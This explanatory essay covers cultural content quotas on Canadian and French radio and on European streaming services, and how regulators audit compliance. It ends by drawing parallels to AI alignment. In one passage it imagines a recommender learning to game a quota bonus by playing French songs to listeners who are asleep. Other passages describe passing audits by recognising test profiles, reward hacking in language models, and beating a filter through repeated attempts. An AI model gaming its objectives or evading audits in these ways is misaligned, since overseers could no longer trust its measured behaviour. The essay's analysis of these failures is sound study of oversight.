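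### Playing them when few people listen

Some Canadian stations used to play their required Canadian songs in the early morning or after midnight. Critics called these blocks "beaver hours", according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *canadian content*. The Government of Canada's *Radio Regulations, 1986* now require commercial stations to meet the 35% quota for Canadian popular music both over the whole week and on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

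The broadcasters' association asked for the daytime period to run from 5 a.m. to 7 p.m., but the CRTC refused in 2022 because the number of listeners roughly doubles after 6 a.m. Starting at 5 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. would have let stations meet part of the daytime quota while most people were asleep.

ADISQ analysed four Montreal music stations in September 2019. On weekdays, 34% of the songs they played in the daytime were in French, compared with 89% in the evening. If a station with those percentages plays the same number of songs every hour from 6 a.m. to midnight, 52% of the songs it plays are in French. But if four-fifths of its listening takes place in the daytime, only 45% of the songs people hear are in French.

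These numbers come from a campaigner for stricter rules, but they are consistent with data from an independent source. Nielsen BDS, which monitors airplay, reported in 2015 that the French share was lowest in the morning and afternoon, when people drive to and from work.

The weekend figures suggest that the daytime quota works, at least in part. It doesn't apply on Saturdays and Sundays, and only about 11% of the songs these stations played on those days were in French. The weekday share was 34%, well below the required 55% (montages may explain some of that gap) but about three times the weekend share.

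Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, studied 34 French radio stations between 2013 and 2016, combining a log of 11.5 million plays with the audience size in each quarter of an hour. A small audience might be the result of playing French songs rather than the reason for it, so they used only the changes in audience that they could predict from the month, the hour and whether it was a weekend.

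When the quota applied, stations played about 1.5 minutes more French-language music per quarter-hour, a large effect given the average of 3.1 minutes. But when the audience was about 2.7 times as large, they cut French-language music by about 10% and English-language music by only 3%. French-language songs on private stations, which depend more on advertising, reached fewer people than they would have if the stations had played the required share in every quarter-hour. On public stations, the songs reached more people than they would have under that even schedule.

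The shift is real but small, lowering the French share of music in the two languages from 31% to 30% at average values. Most stations also fell short of their quotas, so part of the lost audience on private stations came from playing too little French music overall. The method assumes that time of day affects the playlist only through audience size, but people may want different music at breakfast than at midnight.

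### The same ten songs

The French rules have become more complicated each time stations have found a way around them. *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (Provendier and Victory, 2019), a report by two members of parliament, describes stations that played sixty French titles in one go early in the morning. As a result, a song now counts only if the station plays at least two minutes of it, or the whole song if it is shorter. The quota also covers only hours with a substantial audience, which on weekdays are 6.30 a.m. to 10.30 p.m.

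Repetition was harder to stop. A 2016 law let stations play a French hit as often as they liked, but plays of the most-played titles beyond a certain threshold no longer counted toward the quota. A station that kept repeating its favourites therefore had to add other French songs to meet it. Stations that promised a more varied playlist could have their quota lowered by five percentage points.

The broadcasting regulator found that four major stations then played 23% to 46% more distinct French titles. Provendier and Victory report that between 2015 and early 2019, French-language titles rose from 33 to 46 of the 100 most played songs but fell from three to two of the top ten. The cap didn't apply to foreign songs, so stations could keep repeating an American hit but had less reason to repeat a French one.

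That is bad for a singer hoping for a big hit, but good for the many who would otherwise not be on the radio. Some small independent producers opposed the cap because they had no foreign hits in their catalogues to make up for the lost plays.

Later figures raise doubts about how much of this the cap achieved. The Assemblée nationale published a count for 42 stations in which French-language titles in the top 100 rose from 27 in 2015 to 41 in 2020. The published increase from 2019 to 2020 was 41.4%, which implies only 29 titles in 2019. By this count, almost all of the rise came more than three years after the law, so something else may have caused it.

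### Stretching the definition

Suppliers can adapt to a quota too. In France a song counts as French if more than half of its sung text is in French or a regional language, so a few extra words can make a song qualify. Provendier and Victory say that some very well-known artists know this. They also note that singers stop being "new talent" after two gold records, but that two established singers can become new talent again by recording together. They suggest this may explain some unexpected duets. They had interviewed people in the industry, but they name no songs, so this is little more than gossip.

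On video services, the works that are convenient for meeting the quota are often British, co-produced or from a large country. According to European Audiovisual Observatory figures, subscription catalogues as a whole pass 30% only because works from Britain and other non-EU countries count as European. Iordache and colleagues found only one new Belgian title in their Belgian sample, a film co-produced with France. A service can therefore fill its quota in Belgium with Spanish and British series that it already owns.

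A service can legally fill a quota for "European works" with titles from large European countries, and doing so isn't necessarily an attempt to evade the quota's purpose. These countries make more films, and a service that has paid for a Spanish series will naturally offer it in Belgium as well. But the quota does little for Belgian film-makers if every service fills it this way.

The definition can also produce odd results. One of the most prominent European titles on Disney+ in October 2023 was season four of *The Kardashians*, an American reality show that the researchers counted as a co-production with Britain. They do not establish that Disney+ counted it toward the quota. Prime Video's "Made in Europe" page included *American Psycho*, and the researchers could not work out why.

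### A row of their own

The "Made in Europe" page is also an example of separation. Prime Video linked to it from its top menu, so viewers had to decide to look for European works before they saw any. Disney+ put its European collection in a rotating banner of up to 15 panels at the top of the page. Apple TV+ had no European collection.

Netflix did the most to feature European works on its ordinary homepage, with many rows organized by country or language. By November 2024, Prime Video had also added "Popular European titles" as the third row, where many people would see it.

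Iordache and colleagues had no data on how many people open these pages and rows. The belief that few do rests mainly on statements to regulators from European providers who were arguing against having to create such sections. A service could settle the question by publishing the number of visits.

### In defence of the minimum

Much of this behaviour is lawful. A company that does exactly what a rule requires has met its obligation, and legislators can learn from the loopholes it uses what the rule failed to specify. France learned from its radio stations that it had to define a song's minimum length, which hours count and how often a title can count.

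This defence is fair the first time. It is weaker for the montages, because the CRTC had warned stations in 2006 not to use them to get around the quota. The information is also only useful if someone acts on it, and the CRTC has known about the problem for more than fifteen years.

Quebec's broadcasters make a better argument, that the quota is too high. In the Standing Committee on Official Languages' *Evidence* (2025), Jean-François Leclerc, whose family company owns radio stations, said that music stations in Montreal and Quebec City had lost nearly 60% of their listening time among people aged 18 to 54 in 15 years. He wants a quota of 40%. He said those who leave go to streaming services where Quebec music is 5% or less of what they hear. He cited a 2015 survey by French-language broadcasters, in which respondents aged 16 to 44 wanted 34% of the music on their ideal station to be in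 French. ADISQ found that same share on Montreal stations in the daytime, so the stations may have been giving younger listeners what they asked for.

But the quota is probably not the main reason people are leaving. Between 2017 and 2019, French speakers' listening to French-language stations fell by 7.5%, while English-language stations, which have no French quota, lost 18.4% of their share. The CRTC found no evidence of harm to the stations' business.

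Some companies also do more than the minimum. Foreign streaming services account for 53% of spending on original productions in Spain, though only 12% in Belgium. Provendier and Victory note that Skyrock, a French station that plays a lot of rap, easily meets its quota because so much good rap is in French. Other stations commissioned French songs in genres that had hardly any, which achieves more than moving old songs to the evening.

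ADISQ and Leclerc disagree about the size of the quota, but both want the rules to take more account of how many people are listening. ADISQ proposed basing quotas on the potential audience of each song, and Leclerc suggested extra credit for French songs at peak times. Either change would remove much of the reason to save French songs for the evening. But a station could use the extra credit to play fewer French songs overall.

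### What a recommender might learn

People devised every trick described so far. There is no known case of a recommender learning on its own to meet a cultural quota in a way nobody intended. This is only mildly reassuring, because services publish so little about how they comply that outsiders would probably not notice such a case.

The nearest example is the leveling down that Imana and colleagues found in Meta's system for housing advertisements. The settlement permitted it, and it resulted partly from Meta's own design, so it is not clear evidence that the software found a loophole.

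A recommender might learn to meet a quota without serving its purpose. Suppose a music service rewards its recommender for engagement and adds a bonus for every French song it plays. Some listeners fall asleep or leave the room with the music on. They won't skip anything, so playing them a French song loses no engagement and still earns the bonus. With enough data, the recommender could learn to save French songs for the small hours, much as the Montreal stations saved them for the evening, but nobody at the company would have decided on it.

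A recommender can meet the quota without serving its purpose only if it is rewarded for raising the count and controls something the count ignores, such as whether anyone is listening. A bonus for each French song played in an endless stream gives it much more opportunity to do this than a fixed row of French films does. The service could check its logs to see whether French songs cluster in sessions where nobody has touched the screen for an hour.

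## How compliance is checked

ADISQ could check Montreal's radio stations by recording them for a week and counting the songs. That method doesn't work for a streaming service, because each subscriber sees a different page, which the service may change within the day. How much an auditor can establish depends on the access available through the service, its users or the law.

### From the catalogue to the live system

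| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The published catalogue | The share of qualifying works on offer | Whether the service shows them to anyone |
| Screens from test profiles | What an account with a known history sees | What ordinary subscribers see |
| Data donated by users | What those users saw or watched | What everyone else saw |
| Internal logs | Exposure for every user and position | Whether the records are right, and what a different ranking would have shown |
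| Experiments on the live system | How a rule changes exposure and viewing | Effects that take years |

Anyone with enough time can count the titles in a catalogue without the company's help. The European Audiovisual Observatory does so regularly, and finds that EU works make up 36% of catalogues in France and 26% in Spain. Apart from disputes over labels, this count is nearly all a regulator needs to enforce a catalogue quota, but it doesn't show whether the Leipzig viewer ever sees the shipyard film.

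An auditor can create test profiles, which are accounts set up to record what a service shows to a given kind of user. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. Bots or people act out prepared scenarios, and the auditor records what the platform recommends and looks for a pattern. For example, an auditor might run ten accounts that watch only crime series and ten that also watch French films. Because the auditor chose what each account watched, a consistent difference between the two groups' recommendations must come from their viewing.

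Test accounts differ from those of real subscribers, who may have years of history and share an account with children. The results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and ran into missing code, missing videos and changes to the structure of TikTok's web pages. Unless the original auditors had published the recommendations they recorded, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the videos.

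Real users can also donate data, for example by installing software that records their screens. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites a crowdsourced investigation of YouTube by the Mozilla Foundation. Donated data shows recommendations based on real viewing histories, but people who volunteer for such studies are probably not typical viewers.

A survey panel is a cruder source. Arcom and CNC's *Etude Arcom CNC sur la mise en oeuvre du decret SMAd* (2024), a study by the French broadcasting regulator and the national film centre, used a panel in which about 2,800 people a day report what they watched the day before. The panel counts any film they name as watched in full and does not record films they scrolled past. According to the study, producers wanted a trusted third party to measure audiences because the services' own figures are not comparable with one another.

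With internal logs, a regulator could calculate the exact share of qualifying works on every page instead of sampling. It would still depend on the company to record impressions correctly, much as Meta's independent reviewer had to work from totals that Meta supplied. Logs also cover only the pages the service displayed.

To learn what a rule changes, someone has to run an experiment. A service could exempt a random 1% of its subscribers from the rule and compare their viewing with everyone else's. The experiments at Netflix and Spotify described earlier were designed to answer the companies' own questions.

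### What European regulators do

Most regulators in Europe ask the services what they have done. ERGA's *Report on the transposition and implementation of Article 13 (1)* (2023) surveyed 23 regulators about prominence. All but three gathered some data, and 17 did so by asking providers to describe their measures, either in an open questionnaire or against a list of methods. Only a few, in French-speaking Belgium, Croatia, Portugal and Slovakia, asked for evidence such as screenshots or a description of what the service did on particular dates.

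Only about half of the regulators checked the answers. Twelve of the 23 had completed no assessment of what providers told them. Some lacked the legal power or had received too little data, and others lacked staff or generally trusted the replies. Only French-speaking Belgium, Italy and Malta reported a systematic evaluation. Others made random checks, compared the replies with their own data, or waited for a complaint. (The survey relies on self-reporting too, and its tallies are not entirely consistent. Czechia appears both among the regulators that gather no data and among those that make random checks.)

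Very few regulators could say which prominence measures work. The most common measure was a dedicated section on the homepage, but only Slovenia's regulator named it as the most efficient, while four regulators named promotional campaigns.

Some national systems go further. According to the European Commission, services in French-speaking Belgium had to report how many times people viewed or rented each work during one month, along with the 50 most-watched works of the previous six months. That is more than most regulators get, but it measures viewing rather than exposure. Romania required an annual report on the percentage and visibility of European works. Spanish law provided for no monitoring of on-demand services, so the regulator began making annual requests and inspecting sites if necessary. The Dutch authority collected data every year and made random checks in between. It supervises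 Netflix and Disney+, so much of what Europeans can know about those two companies' compliance depends on this one regulator.

These descriptions date from 2020 to 2023, and practice may have improved. Canada is at an earlier stage. Its regulator has not yet settled on common metrics, which was the dissenting commissioner's main complaint.

It is unclear whether any European authority has fined a streaming service for giving European works too little prominence. The European Commission's account lists the penalties available for on-demand services but no cases in which an authority imposed one. ERGA surveyed regulators but asked about sanctions only in connection with financial contributions. About half of those regulators had not assessed the answers they received, so a lack of fines would be weak evidence that services comply.

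### A French study of three homepages

For the 2024 study, Arcom and CNC went beyond questionnaires and hired Arvester, a Paris consultancy, to record the French homepages of Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+. Arvester did this every second Friday afternoon from October 2023 to March 2024, for a total of 13 days. It used blank profiles, so it saw what a new user sees before the service has any data about them.

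Arvester scored the visibility of every thumbnail (the small picture a user clicks to open a title) from 0 to 100. A large banner at the top of the page scores 100, and a small picture at the end of the last row scores close to 0. Arcom and CNC considered a title easy to reach if its thumbnail scored 50 or more. They followed 61 French works that the three services had helped to finance.

| | Netflix | Prime Video | Disney+ |
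|---|---|---|---|
| French works followed | 26 | 29 | 6 |
| Never on the homepage | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average visibility score | 26 | 64 | 39 |
| Works that reached 50 at least once | 8 | 29 | 6 |
| Thumbnails on the page, 22 March 2024 | 1,420 | 22,099 | 1,457 |

The study concluded that the works were generally well exposed. On Netflix, the works that appeared had an average total score (the sum of all their thumbnails' scores over the 13 days) of 540, compared with 208 for all titles on its homepage. The study left out the eight works that did not appear, and counting them as zero would lower the average to about 374, still above the average for all titles.

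The comparison itself is more doubtful, because the French works were mostly recent productions that the services had paid for, and services promote such works anyway. Comparing them with American originals of the same age would be fairer. The results are also weak evidence about films that a service merely licensed, like the shipyard drama. Because the study followed 61 chosen titles, it did not measure whether French and European works make up the "substantial proportion" of promoted works that the decree requires.

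Scores may not be comparable between services either. The end of the page scores close to zero however long the page is, so the service with the better score could easily be the one that makes viewers scroll further. In March 2024, Prime Video's page was 41,007 pixels high, about 45 times the height of the screen Arvester used, while Netflix's was about nine screens high. If the score fell evenly from top to bottom, Prime Video's average of 64 would put a work about 16 screens down, and Netflix's 26 would put it between six and seven screens down. These are rough estimates, because the study does not publish the exact formula and a work's place within its row also affects its score.

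Prime Video also changed its page during the study. From November to February the page had only 3,500 to 4,000 thumbnails, probably because Amazon was testing a new design, and then it went back to about 20,000. An audit based on a single visit in January would have been out of date by March.

### The audit that Amazon commissioned

Amazon itself later hired Arvester to audit Prime Video and Amazon Music in France and Germany between November 2025 and March 2026. According to Amazon, Arvester set up several profiles with different habits, scanned their homepages every week for eight weeks, and scored nearly 1.5 million thumbnails by position and size.

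European works made up 39% of Prime Video's thumbnails in France and 37% in Germany. French titles made up 18% of the thumbnails in France, and German titles made up 13% in Germany. One test used profiles that watched nothing European for eight weeks. The share of German titles in Germany stayed at 12–13%, while the share of French titles in France rose from 17% to 20%, which Amazon attributes to normal editorial rotation.

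This is more than most regulators have obtained from any service, and it usefully shows that a viewer's habits did not remove local titles from the page. But Amazon's summary reports shares of thumbnails without the scores for position and size, and on a page as long as Prime Video's, those shares reveal very little about what people see.

Suppose a page has 22,099 thumbnails, as it did in March 2024, and 2,873 of them (13%) are German. Suppose also that five of the German titles are among the first five titles of the first five rows, the places that get most of the engagement on Netflix. If the service replaced those five with American series, the German share of the page would fall from 13.00% to 12.98%. The audit would show almost no change in local visibility, even though none of those 25 places would still have a German title.

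In March 2024, Prime Video's French homepage displayed 11,464 different titles, including rentals and titles from add-on channels. With that many titles, the page's European share should be close to the European share of everything Amazon offers. The academic study *Interface real estate* also noted the page's unusual density, and found that Prime Video, like other services, gives priority to its own content. Amazon states that its own studio's productions are only about 4% of thumbnails, which is consistent with the study's finding if those thumbnails are near the top of the page.

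Amazon compares the share of local works among Prime Video's thumbnails with their share of viewing hours across all subscription services. French works make up 18% of the thumbnails and 7% of the viewing, and German works make up 13% and 6%. Amazon concludes that Prime Video shows local works far more than people choose them, but the comparison is badly matched because the viewing figures include competitors. The likely source, Grece and Tran's *SVOD usage in the EU* (2025), pooled viewing in nine countries, and Cineuropa's *L'Observatoire européen de l'audiovisuel publie un nouveau rapport* lists the services as Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max. The relevant figure is the French share of viewing on Prime Video itself, which Amazon knows but omits from its summary. Even with that figure, a large share of thumbnails and a small share of viewing could mean either that viewers dislike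 French films or that the films appear far down the page.

The music results vary more than Amazon suggests. French artists had 44% of the thumbnails on Amazon Music in France, but 35% for listeners who chose no local artists when they signed up. In Germany the figures were 33% and 28%. These shares are still substantial, but personal taste apparently affects them.

The labels came from The Movie Database and MusicBrainz, which volunteers maintain. The labels have the advantage of being independent of Amazon, but they do not follow the legal definition of a European work. MusicBrainz is also one of the sources that gave such different local shares for the same Deezer listeners.

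Amazon chose the auditor, the two countries and the question. Arvester's *Presenting the new analytical tool for the audiovisual industry* lists studios, advertisers, rights holders and institutions among the company's other clients, and the French regulator hired it before Amazon did, so there is no particular reason to doubt its counting. The choice of what to count is a bigger concern. Amazon uses the results to argue against "top-down mandates", but if European works already fill 37–39% of the page, a rule requiring 30% of thumbnails would not require any change and would probably not distort anything. A rule that counted only the first few rows might require a change, but Amazon's summary has no figures for those rows.

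### How many pages an auditor needs

Test profiles and donated pages are samples, so an auditor has to allow for chance. Suppose a law requires 30% of impressions to be of European works and the auditor wants to tell 30% from 27%. If every impression were independent, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error of three percentage points would give

*n* = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.03² ≈ 900 impressions

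But impressions on the same page are not independent. The page of someone who loves French cinema may be half European, while a crime fan's page has hardly any European titles, so a second tile from the same page adds less information than a tile from another viewer's page. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if tiles on the same page are no more alike than tiles from different pages and 1 if each page is all European or all not. For pages of *m* tiles, the sample has to grow by a factor of

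1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 tiles per page and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the auditor needs about 5,300 impressions, or 106 pages. A correlation of 0.1 means that a viewer's European share typically differs from the average by about 14 percentage points.

Even this sample is somewhat small. A service with a true share of 27% would fail the test only about half the time, because its measured share would be above 27% as often as below. To catch such a service four times out of five, the auditor would need about 1,800 independent impressions, or about 10,600 if the impressions came from pages of 50.

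Longer pages are a poor substitute for more viewers. With a correlation of 0.1, a page of any length provides at most as much information as ten independent impressions. At 22,099 thumbnails per page, Amazon's 1.5 million thumbnails would fill fewer than 70 pages, or about four per country per week, and some of those thumbnails came from Amazon Music. Amazon's steady reported shares suggest that its long pages differ from one another much less than in this example, so the estimate for those profiles may be quite precise. But counting more thumbnails does not make a handful of invented viewers representative of millions of real ones.

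If the rule applies to every page, as the French decree's "at any time" might suggest, one page below the minimum proves a breach, but proving compliance is much harder. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen pages and all of them pass, up to 1% of pages could still be in breach (at 95% confidence). For a service that builds ten million pages a day, that is up to 100,000 pages a day.

### Passing the audit without complying

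An audit with test profiles is accurate only if the service treats those profiles like any other user's. A service that recognized them could show them 15 European works in every 50 titles and show everyone else 11. The auditor would measure 30%, while ordinary users got 22%. No evidence has emerged that a streaming service has done this, but it would be hard to detect from the test profiles alone.

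Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied the problem mathematically in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). They note that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a company time to prepare. They also mention two research projects with Meta. In one, scientists found inconsistencies in the data they received. In the other, critics found that Facebook's algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Neither discrepancy shows that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

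In their model, the auditor tests whether the company's answers comply with the rule and whether they look genuine. For the second test, the auditor needs some independent idea of what genuine answers look like. The researchers prove that if the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always pass both tests. If no set of answers were both compliant and believable, the auditor could have condemned the company without an audit. Such a set must therefore exist, and a company that knows the auditor's expectations can give those answers.

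The auditor's reference data must therefore be secret. In the streaming case, they could be pages donated by real subscribers whom the service cannot identify. The service's best strategy is then to change only as many answers as it needs to comply. The chance of catching it depends on how far the secret data are from compliance, relative to how much disagreement the auditor will tolerate. A service that reports a European share of 30% will almost certainly go undetected if the donated pages show 29%, but will probably be caught if they show 15%.

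The theory covers yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, and a company that sees all of the auditor's questions at once. A real auditor of a streaming service could spread its visits over months, which would make the auditor's accounts harder to pick out.

A media regulator could publish exactly how it weights positions while keeping secret which accounts it uses for testing and when. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but not the list of people they are going to audit.

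A company can also manipulate the audit without treating anyone differently. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, in which a developer edits a finished model by hand, from soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many models and presents the one that looks best. An auditor with access to the code and training data would catch hard manipulation, but soft manipulation could go undetected even if the auditor retrained the model from scratch, because the chosen model does come from that code and data.

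Suppose a service has 20 equally engaging versions of its recommender, each of which gives European works 28% of impressions. If an auditor always tests with the same known profiles, which yield 900 independent impressions, each version has about a 9% chance of scoring 30% or more. If the versions' results are independent, there is about an 85% chance that at least one of them will, and the service can deploy that version and pass. The paper proposes preregistration as a remedy. The developer files its plan for choosing a model beforehand, and the auditor checks the code and data against it. For a recommender that engineers update every week, using new profiles for each audit would be simpler.

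A platform can game the measure that an audit uses. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers audits of harmful content in which software scores each post and the regulator limits the average score. A platform can keep showing the same harmful material but choose the wording, caption or thumbnail that scores lowest. In one of the paper's invented catalogues, the best-disguised harmful item scores only 0.10, so a feed made up entirely of harmful items could still have a measured average of 0.20.

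They propose grouping items that mean the same thing and giving every item the highest score in its group. In the same catalogue, every harmful item then scores at least 0.85, so an average score of 0.20 guarantees that at most 23.5% (0.20/0.85) of what users see is harmful. If the groups are right, this guarantee holds whatever the platform does. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, and the guarantee does not cover a company that lobbies over how the regulator draws up the groups.

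A cultural quota rewards a high score instead of a low one, so the same idea works in reverse. If one database lists a co-production as French and another as American, the service will use the listing that helps it meet the quota. A cautious regulator would give the work the lowest credit that any accepted source supports. This would stop services from picking the most favorable label, but the shipyard film would lose its credit if a single volunteer had entered the wrong country.

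Besides changing the label, a service can improve its score without changing what viewers see by lengthening the homepage and filling the bottom with European titles. This works if the measure is a share of the page's thumbnails. For example, a page with 200 European thumbnails out of 1,000 is at 20%. Adding 150 more at the very end brings it to 350 out of 1,150, or just over 30%. Weighting thumbnails by position removes most of the benefit, which is a good reason to prefer Arvester's scores to the shares that Amazon published.

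### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The most obvious way around these problems is to get the data from inside the company. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study systemic risks such as threats to fundamental rights. Regulators can also request data to check compliance with the Act.

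Most film services are outside the Act's scope. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes information at the request of its users. YouTube fits this definition, but Netflix doesn't, whatever its size, because it chooses and licenses its films itself. The Act's definition of a recommender system, which Meßmer and Degeling quote, likewise covers only systems "used by an online platform". Amazon's shop is a very large online platform, but that doesn't make Prime Video's logs open to inspection. A service that offers both licensed works and user uploads, such as podcasts, might be covered for the uploads if enough people use them. A European Commission report on which providers the stricter duties apply to still starts from providers of intermediary services, which carry or host other people's material.

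The EU's quota for European works applies to on-demand services that select their own catalogues, such as Netflix, and not to platforms for users' videos, such as YouTube. Researchers' right to request data on recommendations covers almost the opposite set of services, including YouTube but not Netflix, so they cannot use it to check whether Netflix meets the quota.

Even on YouTube, a researcher would have to connect the request to a systemic risk. The Act names media pluralism as a concern, so a study of whether recommendations make small-language news hard to find might qualify. A request to check how many French comedies Germans see would be harder to justify.

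The Act also requires very large platforms to pay for yearly independent audits by auditors they choose. Before the first audits, Meßmer and Degeling warned that vague standards could lead to "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate. They also stress that a platform has many recommenders. They count at least six on YouTube, including the homepage, search and autoplay, so an audit of the homepage alone would miss most of them. An audit of only Prime Video's homepage would likewise miss most of its recommenders.

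Media regulators can measure exposure without waiting for the Digital Services Act to change. French-speaking Belgium already makes services report the views of every work for one month a year. If it also asked for the number of impressions at each position on the page, it could calculate exposure directly. The services would still be reporting their own figures, but a regulator could check a random sample against pages donated by subscribers.

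## What the case shows about other learned systems

Developers of AI models often want a model to also respect values such as honesty or safety while it does the task they trained it for. They can check the model's output or change what it learns, much as a streaming service can re-rank a list or adjust its recommender's objective. But people, rather than software, caused most of the problems with cultural quotas, so the quotas are less useful as a test of how reliably a model will follow such values than this similarity suggests.

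### The company and the model

A quota puts pressure on two optimizers: a company that maximizes profit within the law, and a recommender that maximizes a score the company's engineers wrote. When Montreal stations packed English songs into montages, their managers had read the regulations and found a definition they could use. The episode is good evidence about regulated companies, but it provides none about trained models because no learned system took part.

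To separate the two, we can ask what would happen if everyone at the company sincerely wanted the quota to work. The montages would stop the same day, but a re-ranker that fills its quota with mislabelled thrillers would continue until someone checked the labels, because showing those thrillers loses the least engagement.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that people who draft contracts and people who design AI both have to turn a goal into something they can implement, and that part of the goal gets lost on the way. This applies to a legislator who writes "30% of titles" and to an engineer who adds a bonus for French films to a recommender's score. The parallel is weaker for whoever receives the instruction, because a station manager knows what parliament wanted and may prefer something else, while a recommender has only the score.

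### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. Only the adversarial kind requires a second actor with its own goals.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, picking the highest scores also tends to pick large errors in the item's favor. For example, say a ranker scores 16 films, and both their true appeal and its errors have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top film will score 2.5 points above the mean, but its true appeal will be only 1.25 points above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart to counter, since a statistician can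 discount high scores in advance. Netflix's homepage model does something similar when it marks down titles it has little data on. Discounting corrects the estimate, but the system still chooses films partly by luck. Under a quota, wrong labels are part of the noise, and they matter much more once a re-ranker starts looking for popular works that count toward the quota.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which the measure was reliable. On an ordinary page, a few more impressions for French films probably lead to a few more people watching them. But a controller with too few qualifying works keeps raising the bonus it gives them until it shows the viewer every one, and by then an extra impression may lead to almost no additional viewing.

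In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. Netflix recommends titles mostly to people who are likely to respond, so a legislator who looked only at the correlation between recommendations and viewing would greatly overestimate how much viewing a mandatory row would produce.

One form of adversarial Goodhart is the cobra effect, named after a story (possibly untrue) about colonial India. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred them. The radio montages fit this pattern, as do the nine short films on Disney+ if the company bought them for the count. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect as a sum:

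agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's measure

A tuned objective has the same form, engagement plus a bonus for each qualifying work. The station manager and the recommender differ in the information they have and in what they can change. The manager could count five English songs as one selection, but a recommender that only ranks films cannot change what counts as a French film, so it cannot use most of the tricks that worked on the radio.

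The damage also depends on how large the rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They proved that the law that applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, and that occasional very large gaps make harm more likely. Exposure quotas therefore call for more care than catalogue quotas, because a single mislabelled hit can distort a count of impressions far more than a count of titles.

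Some disappointing results of quotas have causes other than Goodhart's law. When a service shows a lower-scoring French film to meet a quota, the lost engagement is a direct result of following the rule. An exemption helps explain the low European share on Disney+ in Spain. When one definition of local music includes Angèle and another includes David Guetta, the problem is that nobody has settled what the goal is.

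### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different failure, in which the measure is accurate but incomplete. One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly, so the designers tell the system to maximize only *A* and *B*. The true value is the sum of all four, and users' limited attention imposes a constraint:

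*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

If *A* and *B* start at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7, the total is 16. Shifting attention toward revenue and engagement raises the total at first, and it can reach 20 when all four are at 5. But nothing makes the system stop there. It ends with *A* and *B* at about 7.1 and *C* and *D* at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The general result is that if the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This need not be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is one if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. They also assume that the system pursues the same objective indefinitely.

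In the example, a quota that kept diversity at 5 or above would leave *A* and *B* at about 6.1 each and raise the final total to 17.2. Well-being would still fall to zero because the quota doesn't cover it. Similarly, French law protected the share of radio songs in French but not their variety, so some stations kept repeating a few of them. People chose those songs, but the same mathematics applies to any optimizer.

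Taken literally, the theory predicts that recommenders built for engagement would drive European works down to the minimum. But on the big subscription services, European films' share of film viewing is about the same as their share of the film catalogue, probably because many local works are good for engagement too. The theorem also requires a fixed objective, while engineers revise theirs all the time. And the model assumes that the system measures its chosen attributes correctly, so it cannot explain montages or wrong labels.

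Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first works if the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in its objective is then a real gain. A quota does a small part of this by setting a floor under one attribute. The second is to keep revising the objective to cover whatever people currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. France came fairly close to the second remedy on radio by adding rules as stations found ways around the old ones, while Canada has been much slower to deal with montages.

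### Filters, selection and training

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have close counterparts to the three ways of meeting a quota.

| Recommender | Language model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved places and blocked choices | Filter on finished answers | Depends on correct labels |
| Re-ranking | Selection among several finished answers | Cannot choose what the model did not produce |
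| Tuned objective | Rewards or constraints in training | Can change behaviour nobody meant to change |

A filter blocks rule-breaking answers without changing the model. It has an advantage over a quota because it can always replace a bad answer with a refusal, whereas a streaming service can't leave a row of films empty. Filters are weaker against a model that can try again. If a filter misses 2% of bad answers and an agent makes 50 independent attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

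Some newer checks look inside the model instead. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the AI research company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. A streaming service can check whether a film is French without such probes, provided the film is labeled correctly.

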